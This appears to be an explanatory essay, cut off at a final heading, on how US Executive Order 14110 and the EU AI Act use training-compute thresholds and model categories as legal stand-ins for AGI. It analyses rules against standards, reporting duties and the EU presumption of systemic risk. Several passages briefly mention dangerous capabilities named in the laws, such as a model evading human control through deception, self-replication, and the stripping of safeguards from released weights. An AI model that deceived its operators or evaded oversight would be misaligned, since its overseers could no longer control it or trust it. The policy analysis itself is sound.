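# Compute thresholds and "dual-use foundation model" categories as legal stand-ins for AGI

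## What a compute threshold is and why a law would use one instead of AGI

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, spent on training an AI model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the developer. The United States set one at 10^26 arithmetic operations in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets one at 10^25. Each threshold goes with a category that the drafters described in words: "dual-use foundation model" in the American order and "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the European law.

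Such rules respond to concern about AI systems that are both general and powerful. People often call the most advanced form of such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Neither law uses AGI as its test. AGI has no agreed legal or technical definition, and a legal duty needs a test that a company can apply to its own model and an official can apply later with the same result.

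In *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on regulating the most capable AI systems, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulties of defining which systems a law covers. A law can be under-inclusive, missing systems that pose significant risks, or over-inclusive, covering systems that don't. Nobody can draw the line exactly, so a cautious legislator will accept some over-inclusion and a permissive one some under-inclusion. A company also has to know whether a duty applies to it before the duty falls due, which may be before training starts. Capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense to base a pre-training duty on capabilities that no one has yet observed. Any definition may also become outdated as the technology changes.

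Training compute deals with the timing problem well. It is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that a computer performs as it works through data and adjusts a model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from the speed of the hardware, which engineers state in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 such chips running for a week, or 10,000 running for a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at top speed. The two quantities are easy to confuse. In a set of commentaries on legal definitions of AI, for example, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues criticise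 the European threshold as one of operations "per second", although it is a total.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million for computation alone, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices. Developers plan such runs in detail and can estimate the total compute before training starts, but they can't tell from that total whether the finished model will be dangerous. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that lawmakers use in place of the danger they care about.

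### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long described this kind of choice as one between a rule and a standard. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, Korobkin (2000) gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule, because the driver's speed alone settles whether they broke the law. A law that tells people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because a judge has to consider the driving conditions to decide whether someone broke it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

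Most law falls somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard. Exceptions make a rule more like a standard, because people can no longer predict how a court will treat them. Precedent makes standards more predictable. For example, if the law says that landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, and courts come to treat any apartment without heat as uninhabitable, part of the standard has become a rule.

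A threshold of 10^26 operations is close to the speed limit on this scale. It is not a pure rule, since developers and officials still have to agree on which operations to count, and Heim and Koessler note that no standardised method exists. The European version is even less like a rule because it is a rebuttable presumption. The conclusion follows automatically from the number, but the developer may contest it with evidence. If regulators accepted such challenges often and on grounds nobody could foresee, the threshold would start to work like a standard.

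"AGI" is at the opposite end, and is even vaguer than "reasonable speed". Drivers and judges at least share a rough sense of what reasonable driving is, but experts disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI, because generality is what counts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several definitions, including one that requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A company whose legal duties depended on the term could choose a definition that exempted it, perhaps in good faith. Korobkin cites experiments in which people read the same facts of a lawsuit and found them favourable to whichever side they had been told to play.

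Part of his analysis favours a standard over a number, though. Rules are cheap to administer when the same dispute comes up often. Standards do better when cases are rare and varied, or when the right answer changes with technology. Leaving out a safety device, for example, may be reasonable one year and careless the next. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are few, differ from one another and change quickly, so a standard looks like the better choice on administrative cost alone. The case for a number therefore has to rest on the need to know in advance whom the law binds.

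The drawback of a clear numerical rule is that it fits its purpose poorly. Korobkin imagines an ordinance against noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, which would let a reveller play his stereo at 99 decibels, inches from a sleeping neighbour. A compute threshold would likewise miss a training run that stops just short of it. Over-inclusion can be more tolerable. A ban on leaving any garbage in a park also covers apple cores, which harm nothing, but taking an apple core home is little trouble. In the same way, covering a harmless model imposes a small burden if the duty is to notify a government office, and a large one if the duty is to withhold the model from sale. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend attaching light duties to crude proxies and reserving heavier ones for measures that track risk more closely.

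### Dangerous generality

Judging whether a threshold catches the right models requires a description of the worry that does not come from the laws themselves. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues that is better known as "Levels of AGI", supplies most of that description. It reviews nine attempts to define AGI or something near it, and concludes that a usable definition has to cover both performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

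How well an AI system performs doesn't determine how wide a range of tasks it can attempt. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, beats the world's top scientists at that task, so Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT in September 2023 could attempt a very wide range of tasks but did most of them no better, or only somewhat better, than an unskilled person, so they called it "Emerging AGI". The next level up, "Competent AGI", requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

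Their scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to classify such systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticized this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five grades instead. The dispute matters to someone drafting a law because, if breadth comes in degrees, there is no natural boundary at which a model becomes "general", and somebody has to pick one.

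Autonomy is the remaining dimension, and Morris and colleagues grade it separately, on six levels from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". They treat it as a decision about deployment. Greater capability makes fully autonomous use possible, but designers and users decide how much control to hand over, so a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone. That approach suits product design, but a lawmaker who fears loss of control has to ask what the model could do if human control failed.

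From here on, dangerous generality therefore has three parts: breadth of tasks, level of performance at harmful tasks, and ability to act without human control. They are the standard for judging every number and category that follows. The division comes from "Levels of AGI", but here performance counts only on harmful tasks and autonomy means an ability. The first change matters because a system could perform well at harmful tasks long before anyone would call it AGI. Morris and colleagues point towards this when they warn that a system which acquires strong chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning may be a dangerous combination.

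The levels would be hard to write into a statute because Morris and colleagues decline to propose a benchmark, leaving open which tasks make up generality and what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival ways to settle claims about AGI, also objects that the choice of benchmarks, certification and future revisions all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. A law built on it would leave one of the regulated companies in control of how AGI is measured. The lack of a suitable benchmark persisted in May 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) offered a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities, arguing that existing benchmarks still lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

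### Two readings of the legal categories

The stand-in reading is that the drafters were worried about something like AGI, had no workable test for it, and used a category and a number instead. Schuett and colleagues lend this some support. They note that many scholars think AGI could arrive within years or decades, and find it unsurprising that policymakers therefore want to regulate frontier AI. This is their inference, though, not a drafter's testimony. The wording of the American definition is better evidence, because it includes all three parts of dangerous generality. It covers models that are "applicable across a wide range of contexts" and show "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as evading human control through deception.

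The rival reading is that the drafters were concerned with specific risks, chiefly weapons and cyberattacks, and covered general models only because the models that seemed to pose those risks happened to be general. The same American definition also supports this reading, because its other examples are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating powerful cyberattacks. Neither requires a machine that equals people at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the risks below their "Expert" level to come mainly from human misuse, which is what those two examples describe.

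In Europe, the term "general-purpose" also reflects a drafting problem that legislators faced whether or not they thought generality was dangerous. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the European Commission built its 2021 proposal around the intended purpose of each AI system. After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, legislators had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into a scheme designed for narrow ones.

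A hypothetical model that is excellent at designing toxins but can do nothing else helps distinguish a law aimed at specific risks from one that uses a stand-in for AGI. Drafters concerned with specific risks should have wanted to cover this model, while drafters who wanted a stand-in for AGI could leave it out. The breadth clause in the American definition excludes it, which favours the stand-in reading of the definition, though the order's numerical triggers need to be examined separately. The choice of reading also affects how to judge a threshold's accuracy. A broadly capable model with no talent for weapons or hacking would be wrongly covered if the aim is to address specific risks, but arguably correctly covered if the threshold is a stand-in for AGI.

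### From compute to capability to risk

On either reading, 10^26 is only indirectly related to danger. Heim and Koessler describe the connection in steps. More training compute goes with lower loss, a score of how far a model's predictions miss. Lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk.

The link between compute and loss rests on scaling laws, which researchers have observed in past models but which may not hold for future ones. The link also holds only for a given training method. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so models at a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Post-training, the further training that follows the main run, uses very little compute but can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to estimates that Heim and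 Koessler cite.

Loss is an uneven guide to capability. It can fall smoothly while a particular skill appears to jump, partly because people score many skills as all or nothing, as when they mark a math answer right or wrong. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on a number of these, performance began to improve again with further scaling.

Two equally capable models can pose very different risks, because risk also depends on conditions outside the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point to the number of malicious actors, their skill, their willingness to use a model, and how well society has prepared.

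Each loose link further weakens the relationship between compute and risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, which most social scientists would call strong, and that compute affected risk only through this chain. In a simple linear model the correlations multiply, so compute would correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk.

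A regulator might prefer to limit risk directly, as other industries do. Under American aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues favor a similar approach for AI in principle, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Capability tests are more reliable than those estimates and more closely related to risk than compute is, but they require a model to test, so they come too late for duties that begin before training.

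For this reason, both groups of researchers recommend using compute only as an initial filter. They say a developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the authorities and examine its model, and the results should determine what else it must do. The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates large online platforms in this way. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm either.

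### Timeline

- **October 2023:** President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force, with a presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission issues guidelines that treat 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose.
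- **August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **2026:** Executive Order 14409 introduces the "covered frontier model", a category that depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

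## Executive Order 14110: a capability definition and a 10^26 trigger

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of its 36 pages cover subjects other than dual-use foundation models, including immigration, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Section 3 defines a dual-use foundation model by how developers build it and what it can do, and sets no threshold for training compute. The 10^26-operation threshold appears only in section 4, mainly as a condition for reporting a model to the government.

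The order never uses the terms "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence." This is weak evidence about what worried the drafters, because they had good reason to avoid a term with no agreed definition, whatever they feared. The wording of the order's definition of "dual-use foundation model" is more informative.

### The definition in section 3(k)

"Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military applications. A foundation model is one that developers train on a broad body of data and can then adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) joins the two ideas in a definition with five elements, and a model has to satisfy all of them:

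- Its developer trained it on "broad data".
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learned by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, without labels written by people.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it so that it did.

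Three examples illustrate the last element: helping non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

Breadth, the first part of dangerous generality, enters the definition twice. "Broad data" describes what goes into the model, and the range of contexts describes what people can do with it. Neither phrase comes with a minimum. Three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had examined almost the same pair of ideas as possible legal tests. Twenty-four people from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote the white paper. It suggested that data might count as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, so a huge collection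 of web text would pass but a set of weather records would not. It also warned that such concepts might be too vague for a regulation. It suggested that a regulator could do better by listing the types of model, or the behaviors, that mark a foundation model, but the drafters of the order kept the vague phrases.

The definition describes performance at harmful tasks in the most detail. It sets no benchmark for "high levels of performance", but the weapons example implies a comparison, because it concerns how much easier a model makes the work for non-experts. A tester could estimate that by giving non-experts the same task with and without the model. The list of examples is not exhaustive, and the harms extend to "national economic security", so a model could qualify by posing a danger that the order does not mention.

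The ability to act without human control appears only in the third example, and a model can satisfy the definition without it. A chatbot that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would qualify even if it only answered questions. The third example could describe a model that deceives its own operators or one that helps people hide their activities from oversight. Anderljung and colleagues list an almost identical danger, which they explain as the difficulty of controlling a system that is able and inclined to deceive its users. If the drafters meant the same thing, the third example is about the model's own conduct.

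The parameter count in the order's definition is only a loose proxy for dangerous generality. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gathers estimates of training compute for well-known models, including Meta's Llama-3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-72B. With about 70 and 72 billion parameters, both are large enough for the definition. Llama-3-70B took an estimated 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a sixteenth of 10^26, and Qwen-72B took an estimated 1.3 × 10^24. The two models are nearly equal in size but differ almost fivefold in training compute, and both are far below the reporting threshold. A model with only a few billion parameters would fall outside the definition however dangerous it was.

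### Why safeguards don't count

Commercial models usually come with technical safeguards against misuse, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen. Under the closing sentence of section 3(k), these safeguards don't exempt a model from the definition, which depends on what the model could do without them.

Section 4.6 of the order, which deals with models whose weights are public, helps explain why safeguards don't take a model out of the category. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Section 4.6 lists the removal of safeguards among the security risks of publishing weights, and a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards too. If safeguards did exempt a model, a company could escape the category by adding a filter, and the government might never learn what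 the model could do without it.

The words "easily modified" also extend the definition to models that need some additional training before they become dangerous. The order leaves open how much modification counts as easy. Fine-tuning a model for a few days on public data probably would, and retraining most of it at a cost of millions of dollars probably would not, but many cases fall in between.

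At the next stage, a company still has to describe the measures it has taken to meet safety objectives, so officials can consider the model's capability and its safeguards separately.

### 10^26 as a condition for reporting

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, *potential* dual-use foundation models, because the reporting duties covered planned training as well as finished models. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that made a model or computing cluster reportable. Interim numerical thresholds applied until the Secretary defined those conditions.

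| Section of the order | Condition | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3(k) | Five elements, including tens of billions of parameters; no compute figure | Defines a dual-use foundation model |
| 4.2(b)(i) | More than 10^26 operations in training | Company reports the model |
| 4.2(b)(i) | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Company reports the model |
| 4.2(b)(ii) | Cluster in one data center with links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second | Owner reports the cluster |
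| 4.2(c)(iii) | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of that kind | Model counts as having potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity |

The definition and the compute threshold could cover different models. If Llama-3-70B had been excellent at designing weapons, it would have been a dual-use foundation model, but the interim conditions would not have made it reportable. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only to forecast the weather would have been reportable without being a dual-use foundation model, because the interim condition covered "any model" above the threshold.

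The biological condition departs most clearly from the definition. A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of a genome or the amino acids of a protein, will often fail the requirement of wide applicability and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. Such a model still became reportable at a thousandth of the general threshold, and a few biological models did exceed this lower threshold.

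The definition excludes a toxin-only model, which supports reading it as a stand-in for AGI. The biological trigger supports the rival reading, since it covers narrow models because of one specific danger. But it applies only to models trained on biological sequences, so a toxin-only model trained on chemical structures would fall outside the lower threshold as well.

### Where the number replaces the capability

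Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who uses their machines to train a large model with potential capabilities for malicious cyber activity. Commerce was again supposed to define the technical conditions. Until it did, under section 4.2(c)(iii), a model "shall be considered" to have those capabilities if its training requires more than 10^26 operations and takes place on a cluster of the size in the table.

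Section 4.2(c)(iii) is what lawyers call a deeming provision, because it treats something as true whether or not it is. Exceeding the compute threshold in section 4.2(b) only requires a company to report, and the report may show that the model is harmless. Under section 4.2(c)(iii), the amount of compute settles the question of capability, and a foreign customer cannot rebut the conclusion by showing, for example, that the model only predicts rainfall. This is the order's clearest use of compute as a stand-in, but it stands in for skill at cyberattacks, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

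### How long a reportable cluster takes to reach 10^26

The order uses two different quantities: a total for models and a speed for clusters. Dividing one by the other gives the time that a cluster exactly at the line would need to train a model exactly at the line:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes the cluster runs at its theoretical peak, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40 percent of peak, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations takes a thousandth as long, about 17 minutes at peak and 42 minutes at 40 percent. A cluster of this size would be enormous by 2023 standards, requiring roughly 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

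The cluster condition therefore covers facilities that could train a model past the 10^26 threshold within about a month. A cluster with a tenth of the capacity, running at 40 percent of its peak, would take about 290 days. An American company that trained a model this way would have to report the model but not the cluster. The deeming provision in section 4.2(c)(iii) requires both the model and cluster conditions, so it would not apply at all if a foreign cloud customer trained the same model on the smaller cluster. Splitting the work between two data centers might also avoid the cluster condition, because the order's cluster has to be in a single data center.

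### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) required companies to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how they secured those weights physically and digitally. They also had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and the measures they had taken in response.

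The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on a model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, to replicate or spread itself, and to make it easier for non-state actors to obtain or use biological weapons.

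Unlike the definition, this list doesn't mention deception or chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It adds tool use and self-replication, which both bear on the ability to act without human control. A program that can copy itself to other machines is hard to switch off. The reporting requirement therefore gave autonomy more weight than the definition did. But companies had to report only the results of tests they had already conducted, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report.

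The order used the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure that American industry could supply the military. In a September 2024 proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department cites the act's powers to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of how well industry can support national defense.

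Commerce then had to explain why AI models fell within such a law. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive with foreign rivals, so the government has to know which American companies are building them. In Commerce's account, the government also has to know whether the models are reliable, since a failure in military equipment could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce made these points before raising the possibility that hostile states or other groups might use the models to develop weapons.

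On this account, a dual-use foundation model is primarily something the military must be able to buy. The legal basis also explains why the duties were light. Section 4.2(a) required companies to report information to the government but gave it no power to license a model, stop a training run or delay a release.

### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, but the number was already in circulation. In an appendix on how a regulator might define frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues described a simple approach that would treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute as having the potential for dangerous capabilities, and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example. They also suggested that a regulator might begin by exempting every model below that figure. Both times they used the number as an illustration, and they declined to make a definite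 recommendation.

The order also resembles the white paper in its list of dangerous capabilities. The white paper lists four: biological and chemical weapons in the hands of non-experts, highly persuasive personalized disinformation, offensive cyber capabilities, and evasion of human control. The order omits disinformation and adds radiological and nuclear weapons. On evasion of human control, the white paper says "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order uses the same phrase with "or" instead of "and". This close match makes it likely that the drafters knew the paper or that both texts drew on a common source, but it doesn't show who chose the 10^26 figure or on what evidence.

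The paper's main proposal defines frontier AI by capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. Some contributors preferred to define it as development aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator might identify by asking whether a training run uses more compute than any system already in use. Compute would be a proxy for danger under the main proposal and for advances in generality under the alternative. The same number can serve either purpose, so even proof that the order's drafters took it from the paper would not settle what they meant it to stand for.

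Later public explanations don't settle why the line was at 10^26 either. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a September 2024 Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the people who had crafted such rules acknowledged them as an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from a more powerful next generation. The story quotes no Biden administration official on the choice of number. The closest thing to an official defense came from Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose own bill reused it. He argued in a letter to critics that the threshold excluded many models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told the reporters that the metric had emerged in "good faith" before the order but was starting to become obsolete.

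The ABC News version mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second, which Tulane University's copy of the story corrects. A machine performing 10^26 operations per second would have a million times the capacity at which the order requires a computing cluster to be reported.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* describes the threshold as arbitrary, and in one sense it was, because no experiment had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations rather than at half or twice that amount. The threshold makes more sense in relation to the models that existed at the time. The same paper gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, so the threshold was about four and a half times higher. Anderljung and colleagues had written that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Setting the threshold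 above GPT-4 exempted the models that people had already used and tested, and covered the next generation, which nobody knew much about.

### The proposed reporting rule

The order gave the Commerce Department until January 28, 2024, 90 days, to begin requiring reports. On January 26, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The rule proposed in September 2024 would have replaced this one-time survey with quarterly notifications. Companies would have told BIS about any covered activity planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions.

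Commerce kept the general threshold at 10^26 and left biological models to a separate survey. It raised the connection speed required for a cluster to be reportable to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. Dropping that condition would have made it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between sites.

The draft is inconsistent about how the definition relates to the compute threshold. Commerce's explanation of the rule describes the trigger as a training run for a dual-use foundation model that uses more than 10^26 operations, but the proposed regulation covers "any AI model training run" above that figure. The regulation repeats the section 3(k) definition almost word for word, but the definition matters mainly for the questions BIS would have sent after a company gave notice. A company training a weather model above the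 threshold would have had to notify BIS, and might then have replied that it had no dual-use foundation models to describe.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which works out to about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. It also said the model threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". Commerce expected more companies to reach the thresholds as the technology advanced, but thought updates to the technical conditions might limit how many had to report.

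This implies that the threshold would rise over time. Anderljung and colleagues had considered a threshold that falls over time, to offset improvements in algorithmic efficiency. A regulator that wants to keep watching only the few most advanced developers has to raise the threshold as the field grows, while one that wants to catch every model above a given level of danger has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. The order required regular updates but did not specify which of these aims they should serve.

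Testing developed separately from reporting. In October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the order had called for, made the AI Safety Institute at NIST the government's main contact for voluntary tests of "frontier AI models". The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which treats the ability to act without human control the same way as the weapons risks. The memorandum also says AI may continue to become "more powerful and general-purpose". This wording is closer to the language of AGI than anything in section 3(k), but it appears in a passage about national security policy in general and defines no legal category.

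### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), after it had been in force for less than fifteen months. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, but it removed the instruction that Commerce had been carrying out. Trump's 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation from developers.

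No publicly known model exceeded 10^26 when the order ended. The Associated Press had reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model met the threshold. The highest estimate in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, from the same month, was 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5, half the threshold. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* still placed 10^25 at the frontier and 10^26 above it.

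These statements concern released models and outside estimates, and most commercial developers don't publish their training compute. The Associated Press thought some companies had probably already begun building models above the threshold. Commerce treated the information it collected as confidential, so a company could have reported such a training run in 2024 without the public learning of it.

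## The EU AI Act: systemic risk presumed above 10^25

The AI Act puts general-purpose models in two tiers. Any company that places such a model on the European market has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model usually enters this second tier when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold therefore triggers more duties than the American threshold of 10^26, which only required most companies to report.

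The law calls the company responsible for a model its provider. It applies to any provider, wherever based, that offers a model commercially in the EU, even free of charge. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

In a hypothetical example of the classification, a developer plans to train a language model called Alder on web text and computer code, using 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and to offer it to European customers.

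### Is the model general-purpose?

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. It exempts models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition covers breadth, the first part of dangerous generality, and the Act addresses harm in a later step.

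The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that this wording gives companies no specific criteria to check. The Commission considered a precise list of required tasks and capabilities unworkable, so it chose a training compute threshold instead. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

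The figure is based on Recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The recital treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. The Commission estimated that developers typically use about 10^23 floating-point operations to train a model of that size. It had proposed a lower figure for public consultation, but raised it after deciding that some of the models behind the estimate were unrepresentative because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research.

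The Commission put language on the list because a model that produces it can also use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of abilities, but the Commission included them because they can produce many different pictures.

Alder generates text, and its planned compute is 140 times the indicator of 10^23 FLOP, so it is almost certainly a general-purpose model. But the indicator can be wrong in either direction, in which case the definition takes precedence. A model that does only one thing, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or predicting the weather, isn't general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. A model below 10^23 can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

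This step makes the European category quite different from the American reporting condition. A weather model above 10^26 was reportable in the United States, but in Europe it belongs to neither tier, however much compute it used. The toxin-only model is also outside both tiers, and the Act has no counterpart to the lower American threshold for biological data. The reading of these categories as stand-ins for AGI therefore fits the European law better than the American order.

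The first tier, however, is a poor stand-in for AGI. A model with a billion parameters can write passable text on many subjects, but it is nowhere near matching people across most cognitive tasks. The second tier is the Act's stand-in for AGI, if it has one.

### Does it have high-impact capabilities?

The second tier depends on two definitions. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

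This test compares a model with the most advanced models, not with people, as the usual definition of AGI does. The world's best models would therefore have high-impact capabilities even if they were all harmless. If they all reached AGI, a slightly weaker model might not have high-impact capabilities, even if it were still extremely dangerous.

Article 51(1)(a) calls for technical tools, including benchmarks, to judge whether a model has reached this level, and leaves the Commission to specify them. On a plain reading of the Act, a provider whose model matches the best in the world has to notify the Commission no matter how little compute it used. According to its online FAQ, however, the Commission doesn't expect providers below 10^25 to notify it or meet the extra duties unless it has designated their model. Until it adopts other benchmarks, only compute triggers notification. For now,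 Alder's developer can therefore check the model's training compute without comparing the model to the best in the world.

### The presumption above 10^25

Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Alder exceeds that threshold by 40 percent.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model passes the threshold or the day the developer knows that it will. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. Alder's developer should then report 1.4 × 10^25, to two significant figures, and explain how it calculated the total. If the estimate were 9 × 10^24, the developer would have nothing to report yet, but it would have to keep tracking the total, because later training of the same model also counts.

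A company that keeps quiet risks a fine, and the Commission can classify its model anyway.

### Contesting the presumption

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, Alder's developer may include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof and can argue its case in two ways.

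The more promising argument is that Alder is well behind the best models and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The developer would submit benchmark results or, if training hasn't begun, forecasts of them, along with details such as the model's size, its training data and the tools it is likely to use. Under the guidelines, the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so Alder, at 1.4 times the threshold, has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than a model at 20 times.

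The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, which for Alder is before training starts. The developer therefore has to predict what Alder will be able to do and compare that with what existing models can do. Better models will probably have appeared by the time Alder is finished, but the comparison doesn't take them into account. The Commission's online answers reduce this problem somewhat, since they allow the Commission to consider new information that arrives after the notification.

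The other argument is that Alder matches the best models but still poses no systemic risk. Like the American order, the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens may help the developer meet its duty to reduce risk, but it doesn't take Alder out of the category. The developer would have to show that the model would be safe without the filter. It's hard to imagine a general-purpose model that capable passing this test.

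The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a developer's objection. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the developer a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

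These conditions keep the threshold closer to a rule than a standard, because the provider has to prove that it qualifies for an exception and comply while it waits for a decision.

### Designating a model below the line

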